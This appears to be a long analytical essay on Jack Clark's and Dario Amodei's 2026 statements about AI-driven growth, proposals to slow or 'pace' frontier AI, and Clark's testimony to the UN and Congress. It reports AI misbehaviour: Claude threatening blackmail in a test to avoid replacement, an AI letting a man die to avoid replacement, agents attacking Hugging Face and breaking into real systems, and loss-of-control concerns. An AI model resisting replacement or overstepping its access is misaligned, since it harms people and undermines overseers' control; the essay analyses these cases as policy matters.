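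Clark doesn't deny in any of these remarks that AI could do the work of junior office staff. He disagrees with Amodei, if at all, about how quickly employers will use it that way and how much governments can do about the result. He gives no figure for either, so his view is harder to check than Amodei's.

### The lecture in Bangkok

Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture on 17 October 2026, during the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. He published the text two days later in *Import AI 477* as "Inside the Event Horizon" (Clark 2026). He began with his credentials: he was a human being, there was one of him, and he had needed almost 40 years to gain the experience to give the speech. Later, in a passage Asianet Newsable quoted, he asked what it would mean to run "hundreds or thousands of copies of me simultaneously".

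Clark told the audience that "the singularity is here". He took the idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that progress would become much faster once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it. Clark said 2026 had produced convincing evidence that this had begun, and that the most important consequence would be faster progress in all of science, not just in AI.

His argument starts from a problem economists know well. For about fifty years, most countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher has produced less, as if ideas were getting harder to find. AI could change this by supplying research labour that doesn't take decades to train. It has already transformed programming, and Clark said Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He expected AI to transform science and robotics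 too.

Clark gave examples from three fields:

- In mathematics, people had used AI to propose solutions to famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture, and in many cases the AI had supplied the core insight.
- In biology, researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs that AI had largely designed were in trials.
- In robotics, AI systems were increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment remotely, which could speed up work on batteries and fuel cells.

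Clark imagined a future with a billion virtual researchers, compared with about ten million researchers in the world today, according to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile. Each human scientist would supervise hundreds or thousands of AI experts. Their discoveries would improve technology and infrastructure, making it possible to build better AI.

A hundred times as many researchers wouldn't necessarily make a hundred times as many discoveries. Clark himself starts from the premise that adding researchers has been producing less and less. He had also described practical limits on Odd Lots in June, using the example of a safety researcher who gives nine Claude agents different areas to explore because agents without such direction tend to do formulaic work that "doesn't move the ball forward". Supervising thousands of agents would require either much better agents or far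 less direction for each one. Designing drugs faster also wouldn't remove the wait for patients in trials.

The mathematical results are more persuasive, because they involve the kind of original insight that Clark had found almost no sign of in May. He was right to treat them as important new evidence. But AI depends less on laboratories, patients and permits in mathematics than in any other science, so economists can learn little from these results about how quickly the other sciences will follow.

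Clark also warned that AI that speeds up science could help people make biological or cyber weapons, and that autonomous systems might do research faster than people can supervise. He asked governments for more computing, electricity and capacity for experiments, but also for stricter safety tests, more openness and closer supervision of AI. He said "the window for us to act is a small number of years".

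He had been more specific about biology on Odd Lots, where he suggested checking customers' identities, as banks do, so that drug developers could use the most powerful biological models without everyone else getting them. He pointed out that Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a letter asking for better screening of synthetic DNA. Clark and Amodei don't seem to disagree about this danger.

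In his introduction to the published text, Clark says that the speech "focused primarily on how humanity can share in the benefits of AI", and that he would write more about the risks in coming issues. He partly did so in November, with the sketch of a misaligned AI in issue 480 and the item on sabotage in issue 481. But both comment on individual pieces of research, and neither covers the risks as generally as the speech covers the benefits.

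He emphasized benefits in the lecture, but the day before, at another event in Bangkok, he compared unregulated AI to a racing car without brakes, according to AFP's *Anthropic co-founder renews call for robust regulation of frontier AI*.

### Where the $44 trillion comes from

In the lecture's most widely reported claim, Clark cited an internal model in which US output could climb to $44 trillion in 2030 if AI models "diffuse into the economy in the coming year", as quoted in Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. He acknowledged that this sounded far-fetched and said it would take new industries and inventions.

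Asianet Newsable gives current US output as $30.77 trillion and calls the increase "nearly 50%", but it is 43%. Over four years, that is about 9.4% a year, compounded. If the starting figure is for the whole of 2025, the rise takes five years and the average is closer to 7.5%.

The number comes from a model that Anthropic's economists had published in September. The model came with a technical report, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), and an online tool, *What will our economic future look like?*. Clark helped to start the project and "provided direction throughout". The economists treat every job as a bundle of tasks. AI can help a person with a task, take it over, leave it unchanged or create new ones. A nurse might use AI to draft discharge instructions and let it order supplies, but would still have to bathe patients. Output depends on how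 many tasks AI can do, how much of that work employers give it, and how much more productive it is.

Anthropic measures GDP at 2025 prices, so the rise to $44.4 trillion in its extreme scenario excludes inflation. The table compares that scenario with the other two. The first two columns of figures are Anthropic's, and the rest are calculated from its published shares and the $30.77 trillion starting point.

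| Scenario | US GDP in 2030 | Compared with no AI | Average growth over four years | Goes to workers | Goes to capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% | 2.6% a year | $20.3 trillion | $13.8 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% | 4.2% a year | $20.4 trillion | $15.9 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% | 9.6% a year | $20.1 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

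Workers as a group receive about $20 trillion in every scenario. Without AI, the economy would reach about $33.5 trillion, and at today's share workers would also get about $20 trillion. In the extreme scenario, nearly all of the extra $11 trillion goes to capital owners.

In that scenario, AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge work, does nearly all of it without supervision, and creates almost no new knowledge work for them. Anthropic says this would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Annual growth eventually reaches 15%, so the four-year average is lower. Knowledge workers' pay falls more than 10% below what it would have been without AI, and unemployment rises above typical recession levels.

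The figure Clark used in a speech about benefits comes from the scenario that most resembles Amodei's warning, so the two men were describing different aspects of the same possible economy. The scenario also complicates Clark's point about tax revenue. Governments raise much of their money from wages, and total wages barely change in this scenario, so a windfall would depend on taxing capital.

Clark's condition about adoption is hard to reconcile with what he had told NPR five weeks before. If AI spreads more slowly than people think, it probably won't diffuse through the economy in the coming year, and the $44 trillion won't happen. He didn't contradict himself, because he said "could". But Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) described the model as "forecasting", and it wasn't a forecast. Anthropic doesn't say which scenario is most likely, and some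 economists who read a draft thought the extreme one was better understood as a thought experiment.

Clark's 2025 forecast fits the middle scenario, called "substantial", much better. Growth of 3–5% for four years would bring US output to between $34.6 trillion and $37.4 trillion, and that scenario has $36.3 trillion. The lecture therefore isn't good evidence that Clark now expects growth two or three times as fast as he did in 2025, though it does show that he was willing to present his company's most dramatic scenario to finance officials. Doing so was also somewhat odd in a speech in which he defined the singularity, in Vinge's words, as a point where "our models must be discarded".

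### Ben Moll's objection

The economist Ben Moll commented on Anthropic's draft. In an essay published before the lecture, he and Alex Imas rejected forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. They pointed out that the claim that the world could be ten times richer in 15 years implies growth of 16.6% a year, which would make it a hundred times richer in 30.

Moll thinks five things would all have to go right, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. Automation would have to spread faster than it ever has. People would have to keep spending on whatever AI made cheap, and there would have to be enough demand for all the new output. The economy would have to avoid a major cyber incident that destroyed trust and investment. AI would also have to start improving itself through automated research.

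The point about demand applies to Anthropic's model, in which the economists calculate what the economy could produce but not whether people could afford to buy it. If many office workers lose their income, they will spend less, and companies may have no reason to produce the extra $11 trillion of goods and services. Anthropic admits that it left this out. Some other reviewers thought Anthropic had made the opposite mistake by underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

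Moll also thinks people in AI expect so much because they extrapolate from their own part of the economy to all of it, as industry insiders did during Germany's gas crisis in 2022. Clark reasoned this way on Odd Lots, where he described the changes inside Anthropic as "what I think we'll eventually see in the broader economy". Anthropic is unusually easy for AI to transform, because its staff write software, know the models well and don't need anyone's permission to use them. The broader economy will probably take longer to change, which is consistent with Clark's "eventually" but not with "in the coming year".

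His story about the baby and the advice nurse is still a good argument against his own lecture, because better models alone don't change what a health provider will accept. Business adoption was also growing slowly. Ramp, a payments company, found that the share of businesses paying for AI tools rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1%. About 80% of each group surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like it did in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

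Anton Korinek, one of the economists who built Anthropic's model, said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two would show how fast AI was improving and spreading. Clark's condition for the $44 trillion must be met in the first half of that period.

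## Who called for slowing down, and when?

Anthropic began the year by giving up its own promise to stop. Clark said in May that a slowdown would probably be good, and Amodei began asking AI companies to slow down five weeks before Clark told finance officials in Bangkok how fast the economy could grow. But Anthropic didn't announce a delay to its next model until the end of November.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

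Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 omits it. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate who criticised the company's letter to Congress, later wrote that the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop", in a list that Mowshowitz reproduces.

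Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. There is a reasonable case for it, since a company that stops while a less careful rival carries on may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But the exception is very broad. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months isn't a significant lead, the policy would hardly ever lead to a pause.

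### From May to July

Clark told his Oxford audience on 20 May that if it were possible to "elegantly slow the development of this technology", that "would likely be a good thing" because people would have more time to deal with its implications. He then said that without "a coordinated, global slowdown", the world was left with companies and countries building AI at breakneck speed. He was talking only about a slowdown that all AI developers joined. He didn't say who should arrange it, or what Anthropic would do in the meantime.

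This was still a change for Clark. In 2024 he had disagreed with proposals to halt AI development worldwide, and in the "appropriate fear" speech he had asked companies only to disclose more.

In June, Clark and Favaro warned in a company paper that people could lose control of AI that builds its own successors. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, Amodei called for a government agency that could block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the US aviation regulator can ground aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Until then, Anthropic had mostly asked for disclosure rules. Its proposal covered developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Congress would have had to create the agency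 before Anthropic had to obey it.

A staff letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, and Anthropic publicly endorsed it. Two months later, Amodei, the company's chief executive, took up the phrase in an essay that linked to the letter and argued for pacing at length.

### Three steps

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Under his proposal, companies would take the time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He said this didn't mean halting training or technical progress.

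Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

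He also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so there was little to learn from studying them. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 the models could misbehave in instructive ways, and he thought an extra year or two of research before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted companies to use the time to fix weaknesses in how they monitor and contain models, work on alignment and interpretability, and develop better tests.

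The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes work inside the banks they supervise.
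2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei described four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

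Anthropic committed itself only to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would watch its work but not slow it down, so in September it was still free to train its next model as fast as before. It would go slower if others did too. Starting with evaluators makes sense, because no company can rely on a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody can check it.

The second step also has a legal problem. Competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei wanted governments to allow limited exemptions for safety. In November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addressed the problem in a legal trade publication.

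According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Amodei's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for his plan, and Altman promised to admit evaluators as well. The companies also needed help from the US and Chinese governments. Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

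In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader most.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* went further, arguing that the rules would crush newcomers. It also questioned the evaluators' independence. METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. According to the same article, Anthropic later hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture an obvious reason to avoid criticizing Anthropic.

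But "cartel" doesn't describe the whole plan, since members of a cartel don't usually ask the government to inspect them. In a passage the article quotes, Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing.

### "A collective action problem"

Three days after Amodei published the essay, Clark was asked on public radio why Anthropic didn't just slow down if it thought AI was moving too fast. David Sacks had been making this argument, saying that a company worried about its unreleased models doesn't need anyone else's permission to go slower.

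Clark answered, "We have multiple times in our history slowed down." Inskeep and Al-Waheidi point out that he didn't say what Anthropic had slowed, when, or for how long. Clark then turned to what he considered the real difficulty, saying "there's a collective action problem here."

Two companies might each prefer that both go slowly. But if only one slows down, it loses customers and researchers to the other, and dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as if neither had slowed down. Each company therefore keeps racing.

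RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, used illustrative numbers to explain the argument against stopping alone in the discussion below StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then makes a good outcome less likely. The logic is sound, but the company estimates both probabilities itself, and its rivals may think just as highly of themselves, in which case they would all race if they acted on this argument.

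How to solve the problem depends on what the companies want. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, called "Trust", both players would rather pause but fear that the other will cheat. In another, called "Preemption", both race. Outside inspectors could be enough under Trust, since each side mainly needs to know that the other has stopped, but they would be little use under Preemption, where somebody would have to force the players to slow down.

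Clark seems to believe that AI companies are in the "Trust" situation. He told NPR, "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying." Embedded evaluators would provide that validation. He was also hopeful about rival countries. He wanted the United States to keep its lead over China and restrict exports of powerful chips, but pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had managed to hold arms control talks during the Cold War.

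One weakness of the comparison is that satellites can count missiles, as The New Indian Express notes, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors would need to be inside the building, and China seems much less likely than OpenAI to admit them.

Sacks was right that Anthropic needed nobody's permission to slow down, and Clark didn't deny it. Clark argued that Anthropic wouldn't achieve much by slowing down alone. But permission matters once two companies want to slow down together, because of antitrust law.

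### What had Anthropic slowed?

Clark could have given NPR at least two examples. In his reply to Calvin that autumn, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Before then, only a limited set of partners could use them, to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He thought Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. The decision delayed a release, but nothing in his account suggests that Anthropic stopped training.

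The other example did involve training. In its security post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause was partial, and it was a response to an accident in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

"Multiple times" is therefore believable, at least if holding back a release counts as slowing down. Details would have made the answer better, because listeners could have judged how much Anthropic had given up. They would also have made the collective action problem look less absolute, since Anthropic had slowed down alone twice in one year and, by Karpf's account, was still winning.

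### Racing at night

On Friday 16 October, Clark was on a panel in Bangkok with Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF. She compared AI to a Formula 1 car and asked how to put up barriers so that it wouldn't kill people if it left the track. Clark said things were worse than that: "I think it's Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes in the cars." The quote appears in Associated Press' *IMF-World Bank Meetings Focus on Global Risks and Potential Benefits of AI* (2026).

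Clark added the darkness and the missing brakes to Georgieva's image of a racing car. He also complained that the toys he buys for his children are more heavily regulated than "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job". He wanted rules that the companies would not decide alone, but he didn't call for slowing down, and such rules could still allow fast development. His position was quite close to the checkpoints Amodei had suggested in September, under which a model that reached a certain level of capability would need evidence that it was safe before going further.

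### A speed limit

Amodei published the sequel on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed five principles for a law covering frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a detailed summary:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and not just before releasing it.
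2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with an exception for safety work.
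5. Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is the most original idea. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", recursive self-improvement in which nobody involved understands what is happening. A compulsory wait in each round would limit the speed of the cycle and give people time to examine each model before it started work on the next. He doesn't want to forbid AI companies from using AI for routine parts of their research, which he accepts they have long done.

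The fifth principle is vaguer, since Amodei proposes no thresholds. He prefers this method to a cap on the computing power companies may use for research. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers the cap in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A regulator can measure computing power, but to apply Amodei's rule it would have to judge whether a new model is safe enough, and Lifland thinks the science of assessing these risks is too immature to avoid disputes about that.

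Amodei also wanted any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could demand more, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points. But they are hard to reconcile with a draft bill from Anthropic that had leaked earlier that autumn. According to Calvin, the draft would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very difficult for the federal government to block a model. Amodei had conceded that the company could have handled this better.

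### Two weeks and six weeks

This time Anthropic did slow some of its own work. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

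Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposed for the law. He called the 14-day wait "a first small step" that the company would adopt "as an experiment". He described Anthropic's voluntary measures in general, any of which it was free to drop, as steps "we hope to formalize over time".

The philosophical objection is that this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading the sequel, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate us from the critical point, in which case six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks.

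Lifland's group put both measures into its model of AI progress. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

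Postponing pretraining for six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime.

Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment before training a more powerful model. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. If those changes last, they may matter more than the six-week delay.

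On LessWrong, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, though embedded evaluators could if they had enough access. Mowshowitz says companies have not given such evaluators everything an employee sees, partly to protect trade secrets.

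Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, but a rise is not what one would expect if investors thought Anthropic had made a serious sacrifice.

Others wanted to stop altogether. Greg Casar, the congressman who had demanded answers about Claude's break-ins, wrote, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't, but he didn't say what would change his mind.

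Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei thinks another year or two could make a great difference, and the United States might be able to wait that long without losing its lead. Lifland thinks it will take many years. If he is right, no American lead is long enough, and an agreement with China can no longer be the last and most optional of Amodei's three steps.

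### Was Clark ahead of the company?

The table compares five of these positions.

| Date in 2026 | Text | What would slow down | Who would act | On what condition | Did it bind Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's own development | Anthropic | A significant lead, as Semafor reported | Less than the old policy did |
| 20 May | Clark's Oxford lecture | AI development in general | Everyone | Global coordination | No |
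| June | Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Models that pose an unacceptable risk | A government agency | A new law | No |
| 12 September | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Growth in capabilities | Frontier companies and governments | Agreement with others | Only to admit evaluators |
| 30 November | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Self-improvement, and models without enough safeguards | Regulators, with Anthropic starting early | A new law, except for Anthropic's own steps | To a short wait and a delay, neither of them permanent |

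Clark spoke in favour of a slowdown in May, almost four months before Amodei's September essay and three months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. His lecture was compatible with that decision, because both rested on the reasoning that there is little point in one company stopping while the others carry on. He added that he would like the others to stop too.

Amodei later went beyond Clark's condition that a slowdown be global. He wanted democratic countries to begin without China, and by November Anthropic had delayed a model without waiting for anyone. Clark never published such a plan, and Amodei, as chief executive, could also commit the company to one.

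Clark said plainly in May that a slowdown everyone joined would probably be good. Amodei has been less clear about a full pause, which goes further than a slowdown. He put one at the top of his list of possible international agreements in September, then called pausing undesirable in November, though he may have meant a pause without China. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it.

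None of this shows that Clark persuaded Amodei. They have worked together for a decade, and either could have raised the idea in private long before May. The staff who wrote the July letter may have influenced both of them. Events could also have changed Amodei's mind without Clark's influence, since both reasons he gave in September were developments of that summer. The Hugging Face attack hadn't happened by May, so Clark couldn't have been reacting to it then.

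The best evidence about timing is Amodei's statement in September that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that pacing was needed. If that is accurate, Clark probably told his Oxford audience something Amodei was not yet ready to say.

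## Did Clark speak differently when he represented Anthropic?

Clark was speaking for himself when he told an Oxford audience that a slowdown would be good. He has also addressed governments as Anthropic's representative, including the UN Security Council in July 2023 and a US House committee in June 2025. He spoke more calmly about misalignment to the committee than he did at The Curve three months later. But he gave the committee an earlier date for powerful AI than he had given his newsletter's readers.

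### The Security Council, July 2023

The UN's summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists Clark as a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark told the diplomats in *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (2023) that the world "cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors". He published these remarks on his personal site with a short preface.

Clark described two dangers in the technology itself. People could misuse it, for instance to make biological weapons. It was also unpredictable, because companies were "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". A system might show "subtle problems or tendencies" after its release that nobody had noticed in the laboratory. This is a mild description of misalignment, though he didn't use the word.

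Clark spent more time on power. He asked the council to think of AI as a kind of human labour that was getting cheaper and more capable, and that companies could sell at the speed of a computer. He said that whoever sold it would gain "immense political leverage", and that only a few companies could make it.

He made a more modest request, that governments invest in ways of testing AI systems. He argued that there were no agreed standards, so companies knew much more than the officials supervising them. He was encouraged that many governments were emphasising tests, and listed China's new rules for generative AI alongside European, American and British plans. He didn't mention export controls, and all he said about the speed of progress was that more powerful systems appeared each year.

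Clark told the diplomats in the chamber that corporate power was a problem, but he went further in the preface on his site. He wrote that even if someone completely solved AI safety, it "may not mean much" if power stayed concentrated, because society would become so unstable. He called this view "somewhat controversial".

### The House, June 2025

Two years later, Clark testified before the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His two main points in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) were that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, and that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because the country also had to get safety right. Before the hearing, he told Semafor that the United States had "a whole pile of other work" to do (*Beating China in AI is half the battle*, 2025).

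Clark used Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and gave Anthropic's date, saying that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". That March, he had told Import AI's readers only that it would probably arrive before January 2029. When a congressman asked about regulation, he went further, saying, "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive."

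Clark discussed misalignment under the heading "Accident Risks". In one test, Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails suggesting that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that every major laboratory's models behaved similarly when tested, but that nobody had yet seen this in the real world. He concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

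He gave little support for the first half of that sentence, but he did have figures on misuse. Anthropic had put 24 worrying questions about biological weapons to the latest version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 refused 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Claude was clearly more careful, but it still answered about half of the questions. Representative Haley Stevens later asked him in writing about American models that "consistently refuse" such requests. In his reply in *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) repeated the figures but did not correct her.

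Clark asked Congress for three things:

- stronger controls on exports of advanced chips to China
- more money for the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, so that it could test for national security dangers and for behaviour like the blackmail
- faster adoption of AI across the government, especially by the intelligence agencies

In an addendum, Clark proposed that agencies buy directly from AI labs and that every government worker get an AI assistant. He also called for 50 gigawatts of new electricity capacity by 2027. Anthropic already supplied special Claude models to all 18 intelligence agencies, so it stood to earn money from several of these proposals.

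In his written testimony, Clark didn't warn about the political power of AI companies, his main subject in New York. He still cared about it, since in Import AI that spring he was tracking whether groups without a giant data centre could train large models. The audience probably explains much of the change. China has a permanent seat on the Security Council, and the House committee was investigating Chinese AI. Anthropic was also a much bigger supplier to the US government by 2025. His two official appearances differ from each other at least as much as either differs from his newsletter.

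### "You shouldn't be worried"

At the hearing recorded in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), the chairman introduced Clark as both Anthropic's head of policy and the writer of Import AI. Representative Neal Dunn later brought up a recent issue of the newsletter, in which he had read about Claude's blackmail attempt. He found it disturbing that his computer might turn on him and use his banking data, and asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

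Clark said "you shouldn't be worried" because AI companies research such behaviour and publish their findings, increasingly with the government's help. He said Americans would hear about a problem in an American model, but not in a Chinese one. Dunn asked whether a model could behave well for months and then change. Clark said it could, and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a single model for this. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

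His reaction was reasonable, because Clark had explained how Dunn would find out about dangerous behaviour, not whether the behaviour was dangerous.

The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked about another experiment, in which an AI let a man die to avoid being replaced. Clark began to explain that Anthropic tests its models in extreme situations and publishes research on what they do. Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes," and Clark said, "Correct."

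Clark mostly reassured the committee, even though it was unusually receptive to his fears. Krishnamoorthi had opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and warned about AI breaking loose from human control. Another witness, Mark Beall, said people might lose control of superintelligent systems and called for a classified programme to measure the risk. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford calling the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". If Clark was holding back, it can't have been because the committee would have found the subject too strange.

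Representative Johnson asked whether attention to safety would slow the country down. Clark compared AI to cars, saying that carmakers have sold more cars by adding airbags and seat belts, and that so far "we do not see there being a tradeoff here". Fifteen months later, he told public radio that a company can't easily slow down for safety while its rivals race ahead, which sounds very much like a trade-off. His answer to Johnson makes sense for the kind of reliability that customers will pay for, but it doesn't cover a dangerous model that a company has to hold back.

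### The same argument at The Curve

The table compares the hearing with the October speech.

| | House, June 2025 | The Curve, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Words for the system | "powerful AI" | "a real and mysterious creature" |
| Feelings | "You shouldn't be worried" | "I am also deeply afraid" |
| Evidence | Claude's blackmail in a test | Claude's comments about being tested, and the boat that circled for points |
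| Date | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None for powerful AI |
| After an accident | "really, really extreme overregulation" | Governments able to take far more drastic action |
| Requests | Export controls, government testing, faster adoption | Disclosure that the public forces on companies, and more listening |

Clark made much of the same argument in both places. He said that AI was advancing fast, that it sometimes did things its makers didn't intend, and that Anthropic's own tests showed this. He also wanted people outside the companies to know more about the problem.

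Clark adapted some claims to his audience, such as his forecast of a crackdown after an accident. He told the House that overregulation "could damage this industry", presenting a transparency law partly as protection for companies. At The Curve, he wanted disclosure so that governments would have good information when the crisis came.

Clark spoke of the creature and his fear in the speech, but not to the committee. He did express feelings to the committee about other subjects, writing that he "truly" believed in America's founding values and telling Krishnamoorthi that he cared "deeply" about keeping advanced chips from China. These are mostly differences of manner, and the speech's image of monsters in a child's bedroom would have been odd in testimony to Congress.

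But the claim that "we can manage it at home" differs in substance from Clark's statement at The Curve that he was frightened because developers can't fully explain or predict their systems. Someone can believe that and still hope to align AI, as Clark does, but it's much harder to reconcile with assuring a congressman that he has no reason to worry. Representing Anthropic doesn't seem to require that assurance, because Clark had told the Security Council that companies didn't understand what they were building.

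In June, Clark treated the fact that companies published their safety research as enough to reassure Dunn, but in October he urged the public to "force" them to publish. He already supported a federal framework with transparency rules in June, so he probably never thought goodwill was enough, but he didn't tell Dunn that.

Clark's written follow-up answers, which he submitted on 10 September, less than four weeks before The Curve, read like company policy. He wrote that "we are very concerned" about the decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, a direct criticism of the Trump administration, so he wasn't always more timid when he spoke for Anthropic. He didn't mention Claude noticing tests or AI designing its successors, but the committee members had asked about military norms, DeepSeek, chips and government purchasing, so the omission proves little.

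### Narrator, agent and translator

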